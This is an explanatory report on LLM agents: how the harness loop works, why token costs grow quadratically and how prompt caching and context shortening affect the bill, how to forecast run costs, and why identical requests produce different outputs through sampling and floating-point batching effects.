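# Cost, controllability and certainty in agents built on large language models

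## How an LLM agent works, and what cost, controllability and certainty mean

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions to carry out a task. Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can look up an order, edit a file or issue a payment, then use the result to choose its next action. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and handle customer requests.

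Ordinary software called the harness feeds the model its input and carries out the actions it requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness that together run a loop, which separates an agent from a single prompt or a workflow. According to *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, while an agent's model chooses the steps as it goes. The loop is also the most common design, used in 42 of the 70 open-source agent projects that Wei (2026) surveyed in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*.

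Anyone who uses an LLM agent wants to know what a run will cost, keep the agent within limits, and be sure of the result. Engineers often describe these three goals as conflicting.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a water bottle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's harness first assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read: the shop's instructions, a list of available tools, and the customer's message. It then sends the context to the model. A request and its reply make up one model call.

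The model reads and writes in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. It builds its reply a token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one, a procedure called sampling. A setting called temperature controls the draw: near zero, the likeliest token almost always wins, while higher values give the others more of a chance. (Even at zero, identical requests can produce different replies, for reasons that lie in the hardware and the way providers batch requests.)

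The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as "look up order" and an order number. The harness, not the model, runs the function, appends the call and its result to the context, and calls the model again. With the order record now in its context, the model may request the returns policy, then the payment details, then the refund. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, or when the harness stops it, for instance at a maximum number of rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

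Each request in Codex is independent, so the harness sends the whole history with each one. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single model call can hold.

The trajectory of a run is its full record, including all model outputs, tool calls and tool results. It can be misleading about what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by telling the customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A verifier is a program, model or person that checks the outcome and accepts or rejects a result before anyone uses it. A verifier can also work inside the loop. In the scheme described in Xu's *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the model draws a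 proposed action from a probability distribution that depends on what it has observed and remembered. A validation step then passes or blocks the proposal, and the harness executes it only if it passes. The position of the check matters most for tool calls with side effects, such as issuing a refund, as opposed to looking up an order.

In this example, with illustrative numbers, the refund agent makes 20 model calls to settle one request. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, which reaches 40,000 tokens by the end. If the earlier steps went right, each step has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the result, such as picking the wrong order or misreading the policy. The example simplifies real runs, in which some steps are riskier than others and an agent sometimes notices and repairs a mistake.

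### Cost

In money, a run costs the tokens it uses times their price:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + any fees for the tools

The harness keeps resending the history, so the cost grows faster than the number of calls. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also count the resources a harness uses to move data between the context and outside storage and to check results. They show that two harnesses with the same model can need very different numbers of calls for the same computation.

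The total cost also includes time and human attention. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a reported figure of about $2 in model usage for one complex task by Manus, a general-purpose agent. If a clerk paid $30 an hour spends two minutes reviewing each refund, each review adds another $1.

A higher bill does not reliably buy a better result. GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, introduced, is a set of 466 real-world questions that are simple for people but take reasoning, web browsing and other tools to answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports both accuracy and dollars for agents on 165 of them:

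| Harness | Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4, high setting | 64.8% | $666 | $4.04 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high setting | 64.2% | $122 | $0.74 |
| Open Deep Research | Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | $1,686 | $10.22 |

The difference between the first two rows is one extra correct answer for $543. The third row had the highest cost and the worst performance, but both its harness and its model setting differ from the first row's, so we can't determine from the table which one was responsible. All these models are now old.

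### Controllability

Controllability is the extent to which an operator can set effective limits on what an agent does and spends. It is easy to write "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions, but whether a limit is effective depends on where it is implemented.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that simulates a shop and an airline. An agent serves customers under a written policy, and a program grades it mainly on the final state of the database. The code of the tools enforces some of the policy's rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error whatever the model wrote, so this rule always holds. Other rules exist only as text and hold only when the model applies them correctly. For example, the baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the agent itself fills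 in the number of bags to charge for.

A limit can also apply to only some of an agent's tools. Codex restricts the files and network connections that its own command-line tool can reach, but Bolin explains that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Wei defines controllability more formally, as the degree to which a system's state is explicit and its rule for picking the next step is a function, so that the same state always leads to the same choice. Agent loops do badly by this definition because the model picks the next step and can choose differently from the same state. The definition is useful for comparing designs, but it mixes control with repeatability. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $100, the operator controls the maximum refund even if nobody can predict which tool the agent will call next.

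### Certainty

Certainty is how well one can know in advance what a run will do (repeatability) and whether its result will be right (correctness). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly treats consistency across runs and the ability to recognise likely failure as separate dimensions of reliability, and it warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines consistency by whether repeated runs give the same outcome along a similar trajectory, a test an agent could pass while being wrong every time.

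In programming, results are often correct but not repeatable, because two runs can produce different code that does the same job. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) gives a test for when such differences matter. Here π(y) stands for the properties of a result y that later steps use, and two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). For a refund, π would include the amount, the account and the order's new status, but not the wording of the apology or the sequence of the agent's lookups.

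An agent can also be repeatable without being correct. Feng and colleagues propose saving an agent's successful run and replaying it on similar tasks. The most literal kind of replay repeats the same clicks or function calls, which is reliable as long as nothing has changed. If the shop has since shortened its return period, the replay will still issue refunds that the new policy doesn't allow. Their design therefore adds checks during the replay and keeps more general versions of the recording for changed conditions.

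Judgments of an agent's correctness can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, for which an agent must write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the 138. For 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. An agent can therefore fail the tests with a working solution, or pass them partly because its model remembers the solution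 from training.

### Two ways to count success

An agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. On GAIA this happens because agents fetch live web pages and chain several steps of reasoning, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out. So each task has a success rate p, and there are two standard ways to extend it to k runs. If the runs are independent and p is known:

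pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k succeed

At k = 1 both equal p. After that they separate quickly:

| Success rate p | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% | over 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% | over 99.9% | 90.4% |

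Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because pass@k overstates how well an agent deals with customers. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten patches, run the tests and keep one that works. It is appropriate when a verifier can find the success among the failures and failed attempts do no harm. Refunds can't be handled this way, because three live attempts could pay the customer three times.

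The formulas apply to one task at a time and can give wrong results if used with a success rate averaged across tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure is much higher because the agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. An operator may therefore be able to find the kinds of request the agent handles reliably and give it only those.

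### The claimed trade-off

In its strongest form, the claim that cost, controllability and certainty trade off against each other is that an operator who improves one must give up some of another or accept an agent that can do less. Greater certainty costs more because every check takes another model call or a person's time, and every repeated run must be paid for again. Tighter control reduces the agent's options, since a limit strict enough to stop a bad action will sometimes stop an unusual action that a hard case needs. Giving the agent more freedom lets it handle more cases, but it also widens the range of things the agent might do, which makes both the bill and the result harder to predict.

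Practitioners report something similar. Anthropic tells developers that agentic systems often perform better but run slower and cost more, that workflows are more predictable than agents, and that autonomy raises costs and can let errors compound. Xu lists autonomy versus controllability and latency versus accuracy among the main design trade-offs, but adds that nobody yet understands them well across domains.

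This is an engineering claim that generalises from existing systems, and it may not hold for a better design. Parts of it have been proved as theorems. Zhao and colleagues study a family of tasks with n dependent steps in which a mistake leaves no later trace. Without feedback on correctness, the number of model calls needed to keep the chance of failure below δ grows in proportion to n log(n/δ), so greater certainty requires more calls. A perfect check after each step removes the logarithmic factor, so adding the check saves money if it is cheap.

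The claim may depend largely on its last clause, about an agent that can do less. Replaying a recorded run takes fewer model calls than working out the task afresh and is easier to constrain and predict, but it loses the ability to cope with something new. Wei's design, which so far exists only on paper, deliberately makes a similar trade. It fixes the plan before execution and rules out some kinds of improvisation in return for control and verifiability. The lost flexibility might matter little to a shop whose refunds nearly all follow the same few patterns, but it would matter much more to a software team that gives its agent a different bug every day.

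## Where an agent's cost comes from and why it is hard to predict

The operator of a long-running agent pays mostly for text that the model has already read. In the refund example, the harness resends a growing history with each call, so the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and 40,000 on the twentieth. Over the twenty calls, it reads 420,000 tokens in total, while the history grows to 40,000.

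### Growth with the square of the number of steps

If each of n calls adds a tokens to the context, call number i reads i × a tokens, and the total input is

a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2

For large n this is close to an²/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. (Instructions of a fixed length at the top of every prompt add a further amount that grows only in proportion to n.)

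At $5 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, the 20-step refund costs $2.10 and a 40-step refund costs $8.20. The second half of the longer run costs $6.10, nearly three times as much as the first half, even if the work in it is no harder.

Adding 2,000 tokens per call is realistic for some everyday uses. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code for their own work. When the context grew from one call to the next, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. Benchmark tasks add less context. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found a median of 42 calls and about 350 new tokens per turn in public SWE-bench runs of 2026 frontier models.

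### Prompt caching

Before a model writes anything, the provider's computers have to process the entire prompt, and they can store the intermediate results. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider loads those results instead of recomputing them. This is called prompt caching, and it suits agents well because each prompt an agent sends begins with a copy of the last one. Zhu and colleagues put the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the price of new input.

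In the refund example, new input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input $0.50:

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | New input | Cached input | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | $2.10 | $0.20 | $0.19 | $0.39 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $8.20 | $0.40 | $0.78 | $1.18 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | $32.40 | $0.80 | $3.16 | $3.96 |

Caching makes the squared term ten times smaller but doesn't remove it. If cached input costs a fraction c of the normal price, the bill is proportional to

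an + c × a × n(n − 1)/2

The two terms are equal at n = 1 + 2/c, which is 21 steps when c is 0.1. In any longer run, re-reading is again the larger part of the input bill. (The table leaves out the separate price that Anthropic sets for writing new text into the cache.)

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching in over 500 sessions in which agents answered research questions by searching the web. Caching cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 46–48% for GPT-4o and by 28–41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and caching those alone saved about as much as caching everything. The results therefore mainly show how much caching saves on long instructions, and a run with a long history could save a different amount.

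The match has to be exact from the first token onwards, so small design choices can be expensive. Lumer and colleagues warn against putting a timestamp, a session number or a user's details near the top of the instructions, because everything after the change loses the discount. Changing the list of tools between calls can have the same effect. They recommend putting anything that varies at the end.

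The discount also expires, because stored results last between five minutes and 24 hours, depending on the provider and settings. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab data that the cached share of a prompt averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous call, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and only 17% after more than an hour. Suppose the refund agent asks the customer a question before its last call, and the customer replies two hours later. If the cache has expired, the shop pays full price for 38,000 tokens of history, and the bill rises from $0.39 to $0.56 even though the agent did nothing differently.

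Re-reading is the largest item in real bills, even when nearly all the input is cached. In the TraceLab sessions, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. At list prices, those tokens made up 59.5% of a total cost of about $40,400, while new input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%. The "new" input includes old text that had dropped out of the cache, usually while a person was reading or typing. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of 15.31 billion input tokens were cached in one Claude Code deployment, and estimates that caching cut the deployment's cost by 88.6%.

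### Sending only what the next step needs

A harness can also avoid the re-reading. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of running a chain of n steps, each of which produces b tokens and depends only on the step before. If the harness replays the full history, the model reads about n²b/2 tokens. If it passes along only the previous result and a short label for the step, the model reads about 2nb tokens, so the input grows in proportion to n instead of n². They also proved that when a harness runs such a chain one step at a time, the model must read at least nb tokens, since every call has to include the previous result.

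They tested this on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026. On an artificial chain of 64 steps, full replay used 7.14 times as much input as sending only what each step depended on. The gap is smaller than the theory might suggest because both versions repeated some fixed text in every call. By the paper's formulas, that text was about five times as long as one step's record. On chains of mathematics problems, where each used the previous answer, the ratio was 11.0. The two ratios fell to 1.72 and 3.05 with caching, though the researchers modelled its effect and did not take it from actual bills.

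They then ran 70 new chains of 16 problems each:

| Method | Input tokens per chain | Chains with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full history at each step | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
| Previous result only, with a check at each step | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |
| All 16 problems in one call | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |

The added check may explain the perfect score in the second row, and the difference between 65 and 67 is too small to be meaningful. But cutting the input by a factor of 11 did no visible harm here. The single call cost even less, so a capable model can sometimes avoid the growth entirely by doing several steps in one call.

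The researchers in this experiment knew what each step would need, but this usually isn't known in advance when an agent is fixing a bug. An error message from step 5 may matter at step 30, which is a good reason to keep the whole history for as long as it fits in the context window.

### What is lost when the history is shortened

When a history gets long, a harness can replace old tool results with a placeholder (masking) or have a model summarise the history and continue from the summary (compaction). Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Compaction was more common in Codex (18.4%) than in Claude Code (4.5%), which fits Codex's shorter context limit.

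Shortening the history loses information, and with caching it can also lose money. If the harness deletes something in the middle, the text after it no longer matches the cache, and the provider has to process that text again at full price. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion pays. Let B be the number of tokens deleted, S the number of tokens after them and R the number of calls still to come. With cached input at a fraction c of the normal price, and if the agent's later actions stay the same, the deletion saves money when

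R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Suppose the refund agent has made ten calls and the harness deletes a 2,000-token tool result with 16,000 tokens after it. Processing those 16,000 tokens again costs an extra 7.2 cents, and each later call saves 0.1 cents. The deletion would take 72 more calls to pay for itself, but the run has only ten left. Deleting large blocks early in a run saves more money than deleting small blocks or deleting late.

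Yang and colleagues tested this and other methods in more than 20,000 runs of open models on coding tasks. Some of their results, compared with leaving the history alone:

| Method | Model | Cost with no cache discount | Cost with cached input at a tenth | Tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask all but the latest ten results | Qwen3.6-27B | −19% | +116% | −0.5 |
| Mask all but the latest ten results | Qwen3-Coder | −25% | +87% | +2.0 |
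| Summarise with a model | Qwen3.6-27B | −14% | +22% | +4.2 |
| Summarise with a model | Qwen3-Coder | +3% | +28% | −0.5 |
| Summarise with a model | Qwen3.8-27B | −53% | −19% | −7.8 |

Masking uses fewer tokens but roughly doubles the bill at current cache prices. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) also reports lower token use but a higher cost on SWE-bench Verified. In the table's last row, summarising saved money, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

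The broken cache explains only part of the extra cost. Yang and colleagues also tried masking in batches, and only when their rule predicted a saving. For Qwen3.6-27B, a calculation that held the agent's actions fixed predicted that such batched masking would save 3–22%. In new runs, masking by the rule cost 2.8% more than leaving the history alone, because the agent took more steps in response to the missing information. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than leaving the history alone across the whole range of current prices, but some saved money at particular prices. These included masking by the rule on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose runs are long.

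The researchers also tried the opposite and started the agent with code that was likely to be relevant. The agent issued 18–34% fewer search and read commands, but in the main experiments the runs cost 33–42% more and did not solve a measurably larger share of tasks. The added code raised the cost of every call until the harness removed it.

A harness may still have to shorten a history to fit the context window, but these methods seem to save much less money than you would expect from their token counts.

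### Where coding agents spend their tokens

The most detailed study of agent spending is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 16,000 runs, in which eight models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times using OpenHands, an open-source harness. The models, all now out of date, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

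Cached re-reading was the largest item in all five phases of the Sonnet 4.5 runs, from setting up to finishing off, in both tokens and dollars. In one run of about 30 rounds, the cost of re-reading rose steadily, and jumps in cost came when the agent brought in something new by opening a file, running tests or writing a script. A large file is therefore expensive to open and adds a little to the cost of every later call.

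Bai and colleagues, discussing Sonnet 4.5, incorrectly write that an output token costs about 80 times as much as a cached one. That ratio matches the GPT-5 prices in their appendix, which are $10 per million output tokens and $0.125 per million cached tokens. Yang and colleagues, citing Anthropic's and OpenAI's price lists, report that output costs five to six times as much as new input, and cached input costs 0.025 to 0.1 times as much as new input. If cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, an output token costs 50 to 60 times as much as a cached one. The TraceLab totals imply a ratio of about 53, since the agents read 281 cached tokens for every token they wrote, and the cached tokens cost 5.3 times as much in total as the output tokens.

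The appendix also has a formula that charges GPT-5's cached input at 0.2 times the normal price, although the prices listed there imply 0.1. If the paper's dollar figures use this formula as printed, those for GPT-5 are too high. Neither problem affects the finding about cached re-reading in Sonnet 4.5, and a ratio of 50 would fit an even smaller role for output.

The paper's headline comparison with chatbots also varies. In the abstract, agentic coding takes 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code or solving a coding puzzle in one reply. In the body, it takes 1,200 times as many as chat and 3,500 times as many as puzzles, so the abstract seems to give only the order of magnitude. The exact figures depend on which chats and puzzles the researchers chose. They attribute the gap to "exponential" growth in input tokens, but resending a steadily growing history produces quadratic growth.

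#### Expensive runs are not better runs

To test whether spending more improves accuracy, Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. When they ranked runs by output tokens instead, accuracy peaked in the middle and fell in the runs with the most output tokens.

Because this compares runs of the same task, the difficulty of the task can't explain the pattern. The comparison still doesn't show that spending causes failure, since an agent that misunderstands a bug early on may run longer because it is failing. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which fits that explanation. For the more expensive models, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

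The choice of model mattered a great deal. On average, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. This wasn't because they attempted harder problems, as the ranking stayed about the same on the 230 tasks that every model solved. On the 100 tasks that no model solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million tokens more than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep trying. (Operators can impose spending caps and stopping rules from outside.)

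### Several agents on one task

Splitting a task among several agents could in principle save money, because the squared term applies to each agent's history separately. Two agents that each did half of a 40-step job would cost 2 × $0.39 = $0.78 with caching, compared with $1.18 for one agent, assuming that neither needs information about the other's work.

Using several agents usually adds to the cost. When one agent sends a message to others, it generates output tokens, and each recipient processes the message as new input, then re-reads it on every later call. Two agents may also open the same files. If their prompts begin with different instructions, they can't share a cached history. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these overheads to a firm's transaction costs, which are what it spends on coordinating its own work.

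*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured the total tokens used by teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the Kimi K2 model, to build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The researchers describe team sizes around eight as efficient.

That description is misleading about cost, because total token use kept rising as the team grew, making one agent the cheapest option by this measure. A larger team might still be worth the money if it finishes sooner or builds something better, but token counts don't measure speed or quality. Wu and colleagues attribute the rising cost to coordination. The number of possible pairs of agents is n(n − 1)/2, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. They also designed a team in which a coordinator handles most communication.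 It used about as many tokens as existing multi-agent systems and produced work of competitive quality, but took longer. All these token counts come from one model and one kind of work, so the figure of eight may not hold elsewhere.

### Predicting the cost of a run

The squared term makes budgeting harder because a run that is longer than average adds more to the cost than an equally shorter run saves. Suppose half of all refunds take 10 steps and half take 30. The average is still 20 steps, but the average cost is $2.60 without caching and $0.44 with it, compared with $2.10 and $0.39 if every refund took 20 steps. A manager who multiplies the average number of steps by a typical price per step will set the budget too low.

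Real costs are much more uneven than this. In the TraceLab data, the median session cost $0.61 and the average session $9.70, while 1% of sessions cost $178 or more. Part of the spread arises because some people ask one question per session and others ask over a hundred. The cost of a single request was less uneven, with a median of $0.33 and an average of $1.01.

#### How much do runs of the same task differ?

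Bai and colleagues compared the four runs of each task and found that the ratio of the most expensive to the least expensive was about 2 on average. They write in their abstract and introduction that one run can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task, but this is an extreme. Others have repeated the 30-fold figure, including El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*.

As a rough calculation, suppose every task had the same spread and costs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An average ratio of 2 over four runs would then mean that a run typically falls within about 40% of the task's median cost, and a 30-fold gap would almost never occur, even in 16,000 runs. So a small number of tasks or runs must be far less stable than the rest. This fits the study's finding that the most expensive tasks also varied most from run to run. A budget that allows for a factor of two is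 reasonable for an ordinary task, but it won't cover the rare run that gets badly stuck.

#### Human estimates of difficulty

Token use varies more between tasks than between runs of the same task. In the same study, the most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest.

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, so it can be used to test whether those estimates predict token use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Human estimates therefore give some indication of an agent's cost, but they are a poor basis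 for quoting a price.

#### Asking the agent

Agents predict their own token use poorly, even after looking at the code. Bai and colleagues let each model explore the project and run existing tests, then asked it to estimate its own token use without fixing the bug. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Most models predicted input less well than output, although input makes up most of the bill.

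All eight models also guessed too low, especially for input. Their estimates stayed within a fairly narrow range even when actual use was in the millions. The prompt included a worked example that might have anchored the answers, so the researchers removed it. Most models then failed to give estimates consistently. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions, but their estimates were further below the true figures, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

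Estimating a task's cost also costs money. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. With Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task. The cheaper estimates might still be useful as a warning that a task will probably be expensive.

#### Forecasts during a run

Forecasts improve once the agent has started. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a small statistical model, trained on records of earlier runs, to update its forecast after each call. Its data covers 11,712 runs of six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of the models Bai and colleagues tested.

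The method tracks how much each stretch of a run adds to the context. If the first stretch adds g tokens and n more calls follow, those calls read an extra n × g tokens in total. A forecast therefore has to estimate both how many calls remain and how many tokens have accumulated in the context so far. For the refund agent, a 10,000-token order history adds 180,000 tokens of re-reading if it arrives in the second call, with 18 calls remaining, but only 10,000 if it arrives in the second-to-last call.

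For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the new method's average error before the run was 144,000 tokens, slightly better than the 152,000 from asking the agent. Updating the forecast during the run reduced the error to 80,000, compared with 115,000 for the best competing method. Across all combinations of models and tasks, the new method was on average 2.2% worse than its strongest competitor before a run and 27.8% better once calls had finished. Much of the information needed for a good forecast apparently doesn't exist until the agent has begun to work.

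Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts' uncertainty ranges were accurate. A 90% range should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The ranges that agents gave for their own costs before a run contained it only 52.7% of the time. The statistical model's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time but were about twice as wide.

A forecaster trained on past runs needs those runs to resemble the new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their forecaster on a kind of task that was not in its training data, the errors of the forecasts it made during a run were 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates. After it had learned from 20 examples of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'.

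Less evidence is available for estimating the cost of a whole software project. El-Ramly proposes a formula that adds up the costs of model use, human oversight and infrastructure, with factors for rejected work and growing context. Its constants don't yet have values, and El-Ramly has not tested it on real projects.

The shop in the refund example has an easier problem, because it mainly needs to predict the total cost of thousands of similar requests. If the standard deviation of a refund's cost is as large as its average, and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the total for 10,000 refunds is only 1% of the total. The larger risk is a change that affects every run at once, such as a new returns policy that takes the agent five more steps to check. Going from 20 steps to 25, an increase of 25%, would raise the cost of each refund by 41%, from $0.39 to $0.55.

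## Why identical requests can produce different outputs

Identical requests to the same model can produce different replies for two reasons. One is sampling, which is deliberate. The other is a side effect of how processors add numbers, and it remains even at temperature zero.

### Deliberate randomness

At each position, the model gives every token i a score zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

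pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen and one scores a point higher, the software picks that token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

A random draw can be repeatable because computers produce random numbers from a formula with a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. On a server that handles many requests at once, each request needs its own random numbers, or its draws would depend on the other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models, calculates noise from each request's seed and adds it to the scores, so the same scores and seed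 always produce the same token. However, the scores can differ between runs.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

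Real formats are usually more precise, but the order of addition still matters. Most later work builds on Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It includes a test with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Shuffling and adding them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, because the routine combines its partial sums in a fixed order. That order can change when the number of requests changes. Thinking Machines Lab argues that outputs from language models mostly don't vary for the reason commonly given, which is that cores finish in an unpredictable order and so their results are added in an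 unpredictable order.

### How a server's load changes the sum

A server generates text for many requests together, in a batch, to use its processors efficiently. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. The routines that run on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for each batch size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers that two cores have to compute for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum so that both cores have something to do. With four requests there is plenty of work, so each core adds up whole sums from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and the computer keeps three digits, the same request gets two different results:

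one request in the batch: (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1010

four requests in the batch: ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1000

No information passes from one customer's request to another's. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same results again. But a customer controls only one of those requests and can't see or repeat the rest.

Prompt caching has a similar effect, so the discount that makes long agent runs affordable also makes them a little less repeatable. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sums are grouped differently depending on how much of a text the server processes as a prompt and how much it generates or loads from the cache. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores after a fresh start with scores after loading part of the prompt from the cache. With the normal settings of vLLM, SGLang's main open-source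 rival, only 3 of 14 pairs were identical to the last binary digit.

Factors other than batching can also change the output. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), rerunning the same computation in the same process gave identical results at only 30% of positions. The paper traced this to one routine in an NVIDIA library. Switching the routine off made the reruns identical without slowing generation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and model of GPUs also affect the output. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in batch size have no effect, because several sizes can use the same order of summation.

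### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding error usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because the best token scores well above the others. But when two tokens nearly tie, with scores of 15.02 and 15.01 for example, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. Every later token then depends on text that includes the different token.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies diverged further after that, and the full 1,000-token replies came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

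Once two replies to the same request diverge, they rarely converge again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two replies to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. In an agent, the first token that differs may be part of a tool call, which changes what the agent reads next.

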